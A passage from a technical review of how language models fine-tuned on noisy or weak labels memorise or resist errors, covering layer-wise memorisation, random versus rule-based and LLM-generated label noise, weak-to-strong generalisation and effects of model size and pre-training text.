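Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested whether the lower layers of language models hold general features and the deeper layers memorise, as studies of image networks had suggested. "First" and "second" in the title refer to the order of the layers rather than to phases of training, so their results don't contradict the sequence of training phases that Tänzer and colleagues described.

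In one study, researchers fine-tuned four 12-layer models, including BERT, on 12 classification tasks. They flipped 15% of the labels at random and trained for 50 passes over the data so that the models would memorise the wrong labels. They also trained a second copy of each model on the original labels, with the same random seed, and then replaced some layers of the first copy with the corresponding layers of the second. If the first copy stopped giving the wrong labels it had memorised, the replaced layers had probably been needed to produce them.

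Replacing a single layer changed fewer than 15% of the memorised labels in most cases. Fully undoing the memorisation meant replacing 7 to 10 layers in one of the models, on the two tasks that the researchers describe in detail. They conclude that memorisation is gradual, with each layer moving the representation of a mislabelled text a little further from its true class and closer to the wrong one. Early layers usually mattered most, because an intervention works best before the representation has moved far.

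The layers involved in memorisation also varied with the task, and deeper layers contributed more on tasks where a model generalised well to new text. Across all models and tasks, the rank correlation between the generalisation score and the depth at which mislabelled examples crossed to the wrong class was 0.75. The crossing happened in early layers for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and in late layers for recognising the type of a question.

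Du and colleagues' arithmetic models fit this correlation. They generalised almost perfectly, and on mislabelled sums they still computed the correct answer, overwriting it with the memorised one only near their output. The researchers decoded each layer's activity into an answer using the model's own output layer. On mislabelled sums, the third of the four layers gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. In the last layer, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%.

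Very small changes were enough for a model to memorise wrong answers. One model had memorised 3536 + 4028 = 6108, although the correct sum is 7564. The neuron with the most influence on this error responded to sums in certain ranges, both before and after memorisation. Its activity for this sum had fallen from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums had become only a little noisier. When the researchers restored the activity from before memorisation throughout a late layer, the model largely lost its memorised answers but still solved new sums.

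This helps to explain how a model can memorise random errors without becoming much worse on new inputs. It also suggests that a memorised error depends on the general solution. In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require it to identify the mentor first. It could have memorised a wrong answer to the whole question without this step, but removing the mentor from its internal activity damaged the memorised answers too. (The damage was milder than for correct answers to new questions.)

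### When wrong labels come first

The main conflicting evidence on whether networks fit correct or wrong labels first comes from modular arithmetic. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, two-layer networks learned to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums returning to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. The training set was half of all possible pairs, some of which had random wrong answers. With three different optimisers, the networks fitted the wrong answers before the correct ones, though the difference in speed was modest.

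Du and colleagues tested whether a model gives the true answer to a mislabelled sum. The modular study instead compared how fast the networks fitted wrong and correct labels before they could add. The networks learned the rule only later, through grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described in *Grokking*. Until then, they had to memorise correct answers as well as wrong ones, and they memorised the wrong ones faster.

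Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found that networks can unlearn wrong labels they have memorised. They trained similar networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The networks first fitted every training label, then learned the rule, and finally stopped giving the wrong answers. With 35% of the labels wrong, training accuracy ended near 65%, because the networks gave the true answer even to the mislabelled sums.

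The modular study's figures don't support its claim that wrong labels also come first on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With 20% of the labels wrong, the network agreed with 10.75% of the wrong labels and 2.89% of the correct ones after the first pass. A network that had memorised nothing and gave the true digit for 2.89% of all images would do almost the same. Its remaining answers would be spread over the nine other digits, so it would agree with a wrong label drawn at random from those nine in (100 − 2.89)/9 = 10.79% of cases. After the second pass, the network agreed with 48.09% of the correct labels. The same calculation predicts agreement with 5.77% of the wrong ones, and the reported figure is 5.71%. The network therefore showed no detectable memorisation of wrong labels, and it agreed with more of them after the first pass because it was still worse than chance at recognising digits.

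That leaves the arithmetic result, and three differences in the set-up could account for it.

The researchers themselves point to their use of full-batch training, which computes every update from the whole training set and so pushes towards the same wrong labels each time. With small batches, the wrong labels vary between updates, so the push towards any one of them is less steady. Consistent with this, Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches made their networks more likely to give the true answer to mislabelled sums. But Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, argue for the opposite effect. In larger batches, the parts of the gradient that belong to single examples cancel out better, so the shared part stands out more. By that argument, full-batch training should favour the general pattern. Both effects may exist, and it is unclear which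 is larger in ordinary fine-tuning. Du and colleagues used batches of 2,048 out of 40,000 sums, so batch size could explain part of the difference between the two arithmetic studies.

The lack of pre-training alone can't explain this. Du and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, and those models still gave the correct first digit after about 200 passes over each wrong answer. Baygorrea and Gomes' networks had no pre-training either. After five passes over MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, the networks gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images. With 80% of the labels wrong, they still gave it for 83% of those images.

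The task itself probably matters more. In ordinary addition, a model can make progress with a crude pattern. For two four-digit numbers, a table that predicts the first digit of the sum from their first digits alone is right about half the time. In modular addition, knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the result, because for any first number, the 113 possible second numbers give 113 different answers.

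A rough estimate, which is not in the study, suggests that this balance even puts the correct answers at a disadvantage. The estimate covers only the part of the network's response that depends on the first number. If m training pairs with the same first number have correct labels, their answers are all different and compete with each other, so the initial push towards each is proportional to 1 − m/113. Random wrong answers sometimes repeat, which makes them slightly easier to fit as a group, and the push towards each is close to 1. The push towards each correct answer is 0.65 with 30% noise, where m is about 40, but only 0.52 with 5% noise, where m is about 54. This would explain why the wrong answers had a greater advantage at low noise.

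Text classification with a pre-trained model is much closer to ordinary addition in this respect. A single word such as "awful" is good evidence of a review's sentiment, and pre-training has given the model features that connect it with "dreadful" and "a waste of an evening". The model can therefore start learning the general pattern in the first few batches, long before it sees any individual wrong label again.

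## Why errors that follow a pattern are harder to resist

When a rule assigns the labels, its errors all push a model the same way, whereas the effects of random errors partly cancel out. In practice, models resist a rule's errors much less than they resist randomly flipped labels, and in some experiments they fit clean patterns no earlier than the rule's errors.

### Random flips in English, keyword rules in Hausa and Yorùbá

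Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on AGNews after flipping up to 70% of the topic labels uniformly at random. They also fine-tuned multilingual BERT on Hausa and Yorùbá headlines, whose topic labels came from keywords and lists of place names. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test labels. "Stopped early" means training stopped at the best score on a validation set with equally noisy labels.

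| Training labels | Share that is right | Trained on clean labels | Noisy labels, stopped early | Noisy labels, not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, 40% flipped | 60 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AGNews, 70% flipped | 30 | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| Yorùbá, rules | 67 | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Hausa, rules | 50 | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

With 70% of the labels wrong, BERT lost 9 points on AGNews. On Hausa, with half of them wrong, it lost 37. On AGNews, BERT was also far more accurate than its labels. On the headlines it ended two or three points below them, roughly where a model that copied the rules would end. (The label accuracy comes from training headlines and the model's accuracy from test headlines, so a gap this small means little.)

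There is no sign that the models fit clean patterns before noisy labels on the Yorùbá and Hausa headlines either. Early stopping gained 42 points on AGNews with 70% noise, but only one point on Yorùbá and nothing on Hausa. The validation labels came from the same rules as the training labels, so they may have favoured a step at which the model had already learned those rules. But using clean labels to choose the step added only about two points on Yorùbá and one on Hausa, which at best makes the models as accurate as the labels they were trained on.

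The researchers also recorded the loss on every training label at the step where training stopped. They summarised these losses as AUC, the chance in per cent that a random wrong label has a higher loss than a random right one, so an uninformative loss gives 50. On AGNews with 70% random flips, the AUC was above 90, so BERT had fitted the right labels but not most of the wrong ones. On the headlines it was much lower, and the researchers conclude that BERT fits right and wrong labels there at similar rates. This is expected if BERT has learned the rules, because it would then give a low loss to every label they assign, right or wrong. Since the losses were recorded at only one step, they can't show whether right and wrong labels were further apart earlier in training.

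In *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification*, Agro and Aldarmaki (2023) tried to clean the same headlines by discarding labels with high loss. They trained BERT on part of the data, filtered the rest, and repeated this until they had covered the whole set. The share of wrong labels fell only from 50% to 47% on Hausa and from 33% to 31% on Yorùbá. A BERT retrained on the cleaned data was no better on Hausa and 2.5 points worse on Yorùbá. By contrast, Tänzer and colleagues' loss-based detector had found over 95% of random errors. Agro and Aldarmaki discarded only labels to which the model gave a probability of about 0.25% or less, so a looser threshold might have caught more errors.

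Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise only on different datasets. AGNews has 108,000 training stories averaging 44 words, while the Hausa set has 2,045 headlines of about 10 words and the Yorùbá set 1,340 of about 13. The Hausa rules also get the class "Nigeria" wrong more often than right, so a model would learn to mislabel that class even if the errors had no link to the wording of the headlines. These differences make it unclear how much of the 37-point loss comes from the pattern in the text.

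### Six sources of error in one dataset

*NoiseBench* avoids this problem by keeping the text fixed. It takes 5,885 sentences from CoNLL-03 and combines a corrected set of entity labels with six noisy ones:

- Expert: the original CoNLL-03 annotation, before the corrections.
- Crowd: a majority vote among crowd workers.
- Crowd++: the same workers' labels, but with the correct label wherever at least one worker gave it.
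- Distant: matches with Wikidata and other lists of names.
- Weak: a majority vote over 16 automatic sources, such as a list of first names.
- LLM: the answers of GPT-3.5, prompted with one example.

The researchers simulated each set in two ways. Uniform noise flips labels at random at about the same rate. Class-dependent noise copies how often the real labels confuse each class with every other class, but picks the affected words at random. In one sentence, the crowd workers understandably failed to mark "Olympic", while the simulation left out "Zurich".

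The table shows F1 on clean test labels for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, after ten passes through the training data. The model scores 94.0 when trained on clean labels. The noise level is 100 minus the F1 of the training labels.

| Source | Noise level | Real errors | Class-dependent noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5.5 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd++ | 15.3 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
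| Distant | 31.3 | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd | 36.6 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Weak | 40.4 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| LLM | 45.6 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Real errors lower the model's score by 17 points more than uniform ones on average. Class-dependent noise, which is random except that it depends on the true class, already accounts for 14.5 of those points. Much of the extra damage therefore comes from errors being unevenly spread across classes. If annotators miss most organisations, the most probable label for an organisation is "no name", and a model that learns the label statistics perfectly will miss them too.

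The other 2.5 points come from the link between the errors and the wording. This is probably an underestimate, because the class-dependent labels were noisier than the real labels they were modeled on (39.2% against 31.3% for Distant). For the expert errors, the link to the wording accounts for nearly all of the loss, which was 4.2 points with the real errors and 0.3 with the class-dependent ones.

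The link between errors and wording matters more for when the model fits the errors. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model for 100 passes and scored it on its own training sentences after each pass, against both the noisy and the clean labels. With class-dependent noise, the clean score stayed higher during the early passes, and the model fitted the errors much later. With real errors from any of the six sources, the noisy score was higher from the start, as it was with expert and LLM errors in German.

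*NoiseBench* calls this immediate memorisation, but much of it is probably pattern learning. The paper also suggests that real errors contain patterns a model can extract, and results on the test sentences support this. Models trained on real errors did badly on names that had been mislabelled in training, while models trained on light simulated noise labelled such names about as well as other names. Models trained on most of the noisy sets also often mistook organisations for places, unlike the model trained on clean labels.

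Realistic errors don't always do this much damage. Agro and Aldarmaki also replaced labels with ones that other annotators had given to the same items. At a 30% error rate, BERT lost 18 points at tagging parts of speech in tweets, but only 3 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset for the second task has about 30 times as many training examples, and the researchers suspect that many of its original labels were debatable, in which case some of the "wrong" labels were acceptable answers.

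### With and without pre-training

Tänzer and colleagues attributed BERT's delay in fitting random errors mostly to pre-training, because a BERT with random starting weights showed no delay. *NoiseBench* includes the same comparison for real errors, using the Crowd++ labels and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Both the pre-trained network and the one with random starting weights fitted the noisy labels early, with a large gap between the noisy and the clean score.

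The evidence that pre-training delays memorisation therefore covers only random errors. When errors depend on the text, pre-training may not delay memorisation at all.

However, the researchers ran this test on only one source of errors and show no matching run with simulated noise. Pre-training might still change how fast the network fits the errors without changing which score is higher. Crowd++ is also unusually hard. One correct worker was enough to repair a label, so the remaining errors are on texts that no worker labeled correctly, presumably because those texts are easy to misread.

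### Errors made by language models

Many weak labels now come from large language models. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) labeled four named entity datasets with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large on those labels. All scores are F1 on clean test labels.

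| Dataset | Model fine-tuned on the LLM's labels | LLM itself | Same model with clean training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 84.4 | 83.5 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 71.2 | 74.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 70.3 | 73.4 | 79.7 |
| OntoNotes | 65.5 | 66.2 | 82.0 |

The fine-tuned model never beats its LLM annotator by more than a point, and it tends to make errors in the same places. On test text, the LLM had also erred on about 80% of the names the model missed, about 80% of those it marked with the wrong boundaries, and 55% of those it gave the wrong type. Some of this overlap must come from names that are hard for both models, such as obscure ones. But the same network makes far fewer errors after training on clean labels, so it probably learned many of its errors from the LLM's labels.

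The researchers also used the clean labels to remove every wrong label from the loss. DistilBERT then scored almost as well as it did with clean training data, so it was able to do the task. Removing only the wrong labels that the model currently disagreed with helped less, as we would expect if the model had already fitted some of the errors, because this method leaves those in.

In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025), Ye, Zhang and colleagues compared kinds of label error on SemEval, one of the eight datasets in the 2023 experiment. With half the labels flipped uniformly, BERT scored 65.1%, 15 points above the accuracy of its labels. They also trained BERT on ten sets of labels from five LLMs, with accuracies ranging from 41% to 58%. BERT beat the accuracy of these labels by only 3.6 points on average, and in one case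 scored slightly below it. Different LLMs confused similar pairs of classes, which suggests that the errors depend more on the task than on the particular LLM. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) reports the same tendency outside text classification, with LLM errors concentrated on a few plausible classes.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how much this concentration matters. They fine-tuned a pre-trained encoder to answer questions about 2,818 short messages, such as which department should handle a ticket. The encoder lost 3.4 points when 20% of the labels were replaced with other options chosen at random, and 7.4 points when 20% were replaced with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right one. A word-counting classifier without pre-training lost 6.9 and 10.1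 points on the same labels. The encoder's loss was therefore about half the classifier's for random errors, but about three-quarters of it for confusable ones.

Each of the encoder's noise results comes from a single run. The researchers also identified the confusable options from the test messages, which may exaggerate the damage. Real LLM errors seem to fall between the two simulations. When a second LLM disagreed with the test labels, it picked the confusable option in 11 to 18 of 33 cases, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The exact count depends on how much the disputed messages helped define which options were confusable.

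### Why RoBERTa could still take an early lead

In the 2023 experiment, RoBERTa-base became more accurate than its rule-made labels for a while, which seems to conflict with these results. This is partly because Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested their models on new texts, whereas the loss analysis and the *NoiseBench* curves measure fit to training labels. A model can fit many wrong training labels and still be more accurate than those labels on new text.

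This can be checked on CoNLL-03, which both studies used with rule-made labels of nearly the same quality (an F1 of 60.4 in the 2023 experiment and 59.6 in *NoiseBench*). On new text, the *NoiseBench* model scored 65.9 after ten passes and 67.0 after its best pass. That is six or seven points higher than its labels, even though it had fitted their errors from the start. The same is true of every other label source in *NoiseBench* except the experts, whose labels are already more accurate than a model trained on clean data.

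The *NoiseBench* curves could also miss an early lead for clean labels over noisy ones if it was as short as RoBERTa's. The first score comes after one pass through the training data, which takes about 150 steps, and the 2023 plots mostly end at 100 steps.

Hausa and Yorùbá are harder to explain, because the models failed to beat their labels there even on new text. The error rate alone can't be the reason. The Yorùbá labels are 67% correct, and Zhu, Shen and colleagues describe an early lead across datasets that include TREC (63%) and ChemProt (55%), though they don't give figures for each dataset. A small training set doesn't seem to rule out a lead either, since SemEval has only 1,749 training sentences. How the errors are distributed may matter more. The two-feature model learns the truth first only if the truth agrees with the labels more than half the time, which isn't the case for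 the Hausa class "Nigeria".

Poor coverage of the two languages in pre-training is another possible explanation. Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested only English and leave low-resource languages as an open question. If the multilingual model has seen little Hausa, it resembles the RoBERTa pre-trained on ten million words, which also couldn't become more accurate than its labels. The Hausa result would then support the idea that a model needs a lot of pre-training text to resist rule-made errors. However, the model did better on Hausa than on Yorùbá with clean labels, and its performance still dropped far more on Hausa when the labels came from rules. The English *NoiseBench* results also show that a model can fit patterned errors quickly even in a language that pre-training covers well.

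Errors may also be harder to resist when they follow a rule that is natural to the model, though this reason has the least evidence. The IMDb keyword list is arbitrary, whereas "mentions an African country" is a category that a language model may well have learned in pre-training. Mistakes by people and by LLMs often depend on meaning too, so more pre-training text could make them easier to fit and shorten the lead that clean patterns have over them. The expert errors in *NoiseBench* show that the link between errors and wording matters even at a fixed error rate, but nobody seems to have measured how easily a model can extract any of these patterns. Lovering and colleagues' description lengths would be a suitable measure.

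Two fairly small experiments would narrow down the causes. Flipping half of the Hausa labels at random would show whether the model resists any noise at all in that language. Fine-tuning the same multilingual model on about 2,000 English headlines, labeled by similar place-name rules, would show whether it can be more accurate than such rules in a language that is well represented in its pre-training data.

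## Larger models and trillions of tokens

RoBERTa-base has 125 million parameters and was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. Current models can have a thousand times as many parameters and be pre-trained on hundreds of times as much text. Developers usually increase both together, but model size and the amount of text could affect training on weak labels differently. Few experiments change one while holding the other fixed.

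### Larger students of weaker teachers

Most of the evidence on larger models comes from weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model is trained on a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model, the teacher, on true labels. They then used it to label new examples and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels alone. All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared a general architecture and pre-training dataset, but their pre-training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. Compute grows with both parameters and tokens processed, so a larger student may also have been pre-trained on more tokens.

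The researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the same student trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the wrong labels did no harm. For example, in a side experiment with photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, and the students were linear classifiers on top of two frozen networks.

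| Student's network | Ceiling | Trained on AlexNet's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 42% |

The better network gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of the gap between its weak supervisor and its ceiling, because its ceiling was higher. Performance gap recovered (PGR) can therefore fall even when accuracy rises.

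The main results differ a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, each with two classes | above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more when the two models are close in size | falls |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | about 10%, almost never above 20% | little change |

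Scale helps at least on the language tasks, which include sentiment analysis and are the most similar to the weak-label experiment with RoBERTa. Nobody seems to know why results on the chatbot task are so much worse, and Burns and colleagues list this among their open questions.

Many students also gained and then lost accuracy, as RoBERTa-base did. On the chatbot task, this often happened when the student was much larger than its teacher, and the decline began well before the end of a single pass through the data. The student had seen no example twice by then, so it can't have been memorising individual labels over repeated passes. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training. Stopping at the step with the best true score would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot task and 15 on the language tasks, but a real user wouldn't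 have the true labels needed to find that step.

The student can keep the relevant knowledge even when its accuracy declines. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used true labels to train a linear classifier on the student's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time before the student was fine-tuned and 78% after the student was fine-tuned on the weak labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answer easier to read from the student's internal activity, although the student's own answers repeated some of the labels' errors.

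### Which errors a larger student copies

In these experiments, larger students agreed less with their teacher's errors, even though a model with more parameters has more capacity to fit them. With two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong label gives the right answer, so this is largely the same finding as larger students correcting more errors. The researchers suggest that pre-trained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pre-trained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

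They tested this by changing the errors and keeping their number fixed. They took one model's internal features for a set of science questions, and trained each teacher on only the first k of them. The student was a linear classifier on all the features, so it could copy any teacher exactly by ignoring the rest. Three kinds of label gave these results:

| Labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
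| The teacher's own answers | hardly better than the teacher |
| True labels with random flips, equally accurate | much better than the labels |
| One teacher's answers with random flips added | about as good as that teacher before the flips |

In the last row, the student removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones. Of the results in the literature on larger models, this one most clearly shows the difference between random and patterned label noise, although the classifiers were simple linear ones. A student that had all of its teacher's features and more gained almost nothing from the extra features.

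With full fine-tuning, the type of error also affected how quickly the students learned it. When the researchers flipped the labels of the longest prompts, a pattern that a model can detect from length alone, the students learned these errors much faster than a weaker model's errors. With random flips at the same error rate, the students often kept improving throughout training. In an extreme test, where every prompt contained the teacher's answer in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", the average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002.

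Larger models may also be better at adopting a rule that contradicts the usual meaning of words. Wen and colleagues gave OLMo3 models prompts with worked examples from eight sentiment and topic datasets in which every label was reversed, so that "a great movie" was labeled negative. On IMDb, the small models consistently kept to the usual meaning, while the large ones often followed the reversed labels. The researchers count this as success because the model has worked out the task from the examples, but the same ability may lead larger models to learn the errors in weak labels. However, these examples were in a prompt, not in fine-tuning data, and all their labels were reversed, whereas most weak labels are correct.

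A larger model may be better at the task, which would help it avoid the errors in its labels, but it may also be better at recognising the rule behind those errors, which would help it reproduce them. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the first effect was usually stronger on language tasks, but their teachers were neural networks, whose errors were probably harder to recognise than errors that follow a keyword list. The researchers expect the second effect to be relatively stronger in future models supervised by people, since a model trained on human text should be very good at predicting human mistakes.

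### Faster memorisation

The risk with random errors is that the model memorises them, and larger models appear to memorise faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They counted a word in the training text as memorised when the model ranked it the most probable word in that position. On a corpus of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the text, even when all sizes used the same learning rate.

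The result was less uniform for models trained to fill gaps in text, like BERT and RoBERTa. On the same corpus, the larger ones memorised the first 60% or so of the text more slowly but reached high percentages faster.

This definition also counts words that a model could predict without having seen the passage. After "the United States of", almost any language model ranks "America" as the most likely next word. RoBERTa's corpus has 39 billion tokens, so the researchers mostly couldn't repeat the text, and measured accuracy on the batch used for each update. In those runs, it is hard to tell whether a model that "memorises" faster is just learning English faster.

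Overfitting doesn't fully explain the speed either. The larger models had generally memorised more of the text before their predictions on new text began to get worse. They also forgot less of what they had memorised as training continued. Better retention could be a disadvantage when a label is wrong, because a smaller model may partly forget the error between passes, while a larger one may keep it and finish memorising it sooner.

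Tirumala and colleagues also found that models memorise nouns and numbers before verbs and adjectives. They suggest that nouns and numbers help identify a particular passage, and adding a unique number to every passage did speed up memorisation. A film title in a mislabelled review might therefore make its wrong label easier to memorise. But they did not train on any task labels, and a larger model presumably learns the true pattern faster too. A model's resistance to random errors depends only on how fast it learns the true pattern relative to how fast it memorises the errors, which the study doesn't measure. The study also doesn't test the effect of the amount of earlier training text, because every model started from random weights.

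### Why a student can correct its labels

A student trained to imitate its labels can correct them only if something stops it from fitting the errors separately. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) base their explanation on how the student treats similar examples. Suppose the keyword rule labels "Beautiful pictures, no story" as positive and "Nice to look at, but dull" as negative. A student that treats the two reviews alike has to disagree with one of the labels. If most reviews like these are labelled correctly, the student gets a lower loss by predicting negative for both, which corrects the first label. It also gives the same answer to a similar review that no rule matches, such as "Pretty and empty".

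In the theory, these effects are called pseudo-label correction and coverage expansion. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes both as the basis of learning from noisy or partial labels. The IMDb rules leave about 12% of the training reviews unlabelled, so coverage expansion matters there too.

Two conditions make the argument precise. First, the student must be robust, which means it gives most neighbours of a text the same answer as the text itself. Second, the data must satisfy an expansion condition. Among the texts of one true class, let A be the mislabelled ones and B the correctly labelled ones. If a part of B is above some minimum size and contains a share u of B, its neighbours must make up more than a share c × u of A. If c is large, a robust student that follows most of the correct labels must also classify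 many of the mislabelled texts correctly.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, apply this to examples with two kinds of evidence. Easy features are ones that both models can use, and hard features are ones that only the student can use. These invented reviews show the idea for a teacher that knows only the word "boring":

| Review | Easy feature | Hard feature | What the student can learn from it |
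|---|---|---|---|
| Boring. | yes | no | only the keyword |
| Boring, and I wanted my money back. | yes | yes | that wanting one's money back is a complaint |
| I wanted my money back. | no | yes | little, because the teacher is guessing |

After training on enough reviews like the one in the middle row, the student can correctly classify the last one, so the number of these overlapping examples matters more than the size of the dataset. Shin and colleagues report that the student's improvement over the teacher rose with the share of overlapping examples, both when the teacher was a smaller language model and when it was the merged votes of several weak sources, as with the IMDb rules.

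The theorem also shows how strong the expansion condition has to be. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 40% of the texts that have only hard features, and the best possible student corrects exactly those errors, agrees with every correct label on overlapping texts, and treats neighbouring texts alike. The theorem's upper bound on the student's error is then 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8c, where c is the expansion constant. This bound is zero when c = 1, but at c = 0.5 it equals the teacher's 40% error, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement over the teacher.

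A keyword rule can easily make c small. If most reviews close to "Beautiful pictures, no story" also contain "beautiful" or "handsome", they have the same wrong label, and the student can't use them to correct one another. Which reviews are close depends on the student's features, which pre-training may affect. A model pre-trained on more film criticism may place this review near other complaints, including ones that the rules label correctly. None of these papers measures how these neighbourhoods change with corpus size.

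Another line of theory, which Yao and colleagues review, measures the benefit by how far the student ends up from its teacher. Suppose the student is the closest match to the teacher's answers among a convex set of possible functions, and this set includes the true one. For squared error, the following then holds:

teacher's error ≥ student's error + squared disagreement between student and teacher

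If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the squared disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. Pre-training is supposed to make the student able to represent the true function. But the more functions the student can represent, the more likely it can also represent the teacher's own function. The closest match is then an exact copy of the teacher, so the disagreement and the gain are both zero. This happened with the linear classifiers on science questions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the inequality to a loss that compares output probabilities, again under extra assumptions, and concludes from its bounds that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

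*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) models a student that already has a hard, general skill from pre-training and a teacher that has an easy, task-specific one. Even imperfect labels can transfer the easy skill, so the student ends up with both. If it trains for too long on the teacher's labels, however, it can forget the hard skill. How long the lead lasts in this model therefore depends on how well pre-trained knowledge survives fine-tuning.

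### How much text the student needs

The checkpoint experiment of Yao and colleagues, which keeps the student's size fixed, can be used to estimate roughly how much pre-training text a student needs to beat its teacher. The Pythia-6.9B students failed to beat the teacher at about the first 15 checkpoints. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints up to update 512 and then one every 1,000 updates, with about 2 million tokens per update. Counted in that order, the fifteenth checkpoint comes after 4,000 updates, or about 8 billion tokens.

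This falls between ten million words and RoBERTa-base's 30 billion, a range that Zhu, Shen and colleagues did not test. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly a coincidence. Pythia-6.9B is over 50 times larger than RoBERTa-base, and a different teacher or task would move the crossing point. The model has also had very little training at 4,000 updates, so the figure may reflect the amount of compute as much as the amount of text.

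Yao and colleagues' theory offers a reason why the students' accuracy levelled off later in pre-training. It models pre-training as finding the direction in which the data vary most, and fine-tuning as small steps on the teacher's labels. If the student starts close enough to the truth, the bound on its error moves from a starting value towards a floor of

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

where δ sets the step size, G limits the size of the gradients, μ measures how strongly the true pattern pulls the student towards it, and φ is the bias in the teacher's labels. The quality of pre-training doesn't appear in the floor. It only determines whether the student starts close enough, and after that a better teacher would help more than further pre-training. The two-feature model behaves similarly, since strengthening the true pattern beyond a certain point hardly lengthens the lead.

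In this theory, a student with random starting weights never gets close to the truth, even with perfectly correct labels. It therefore fails with weak labels because it can't learn the task, not because it fails to resist errors. But Yao and colleagues chose a target that is especially hard to learn from scratch, and they acknowledge that students in other theoretical models can beat their teachers without pre-training.

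Before fine-tuning the student on the teacher's preferences between chatbot replies, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which reply people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. A fairly small amount of relevant text helped a model already pre-trained on an enormous general corpus, which suggests that the kind of text still matters at this scale.

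"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes pre-training leakage as a reason its main results may be too optimistic. Pre-training text written by people probably contains many of the test tasks in some form, such as science questions answered on internet forums. The student model may then need the weak labels only to find out which task to do. This is a problem because the paper aims to predict how people could supervise models that know more than any human text contains.

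For ordinary weak labels, leakage may be part of why a larger corpus helps. Billions of words from the web include many reviews in which the writer gives both a verdict and reasons for it, whereas ten million words of Wikipedia and e-books probably include very few. But leakage of class labels can't be the whole explanation, because the image students above beat AlexNet even though DINO pre-training uses no class labels.

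### When more text makes fine-tuning harder

At the scale of trillions of tokens, additional text can make a model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more text. After fine-tuning on one set of chatbot conversations, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. It was roughly as good as a checkpoint pre-trained on half as much text. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint, so a single badly chosen rate can't explain the drop.

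The harm from longer pre-training doesn't appear in every setting. When trained to answer questions about images, OLMo-1B kept improving on that task with more pre-training text, and only its results on some other tasks got worse. The 7-billion-parameter models showed no such drop up to 3 trillion tokens. They may also get worse with enough additional tokens, since OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model has seen only about 430 per parameter after 3 trillion tokens.

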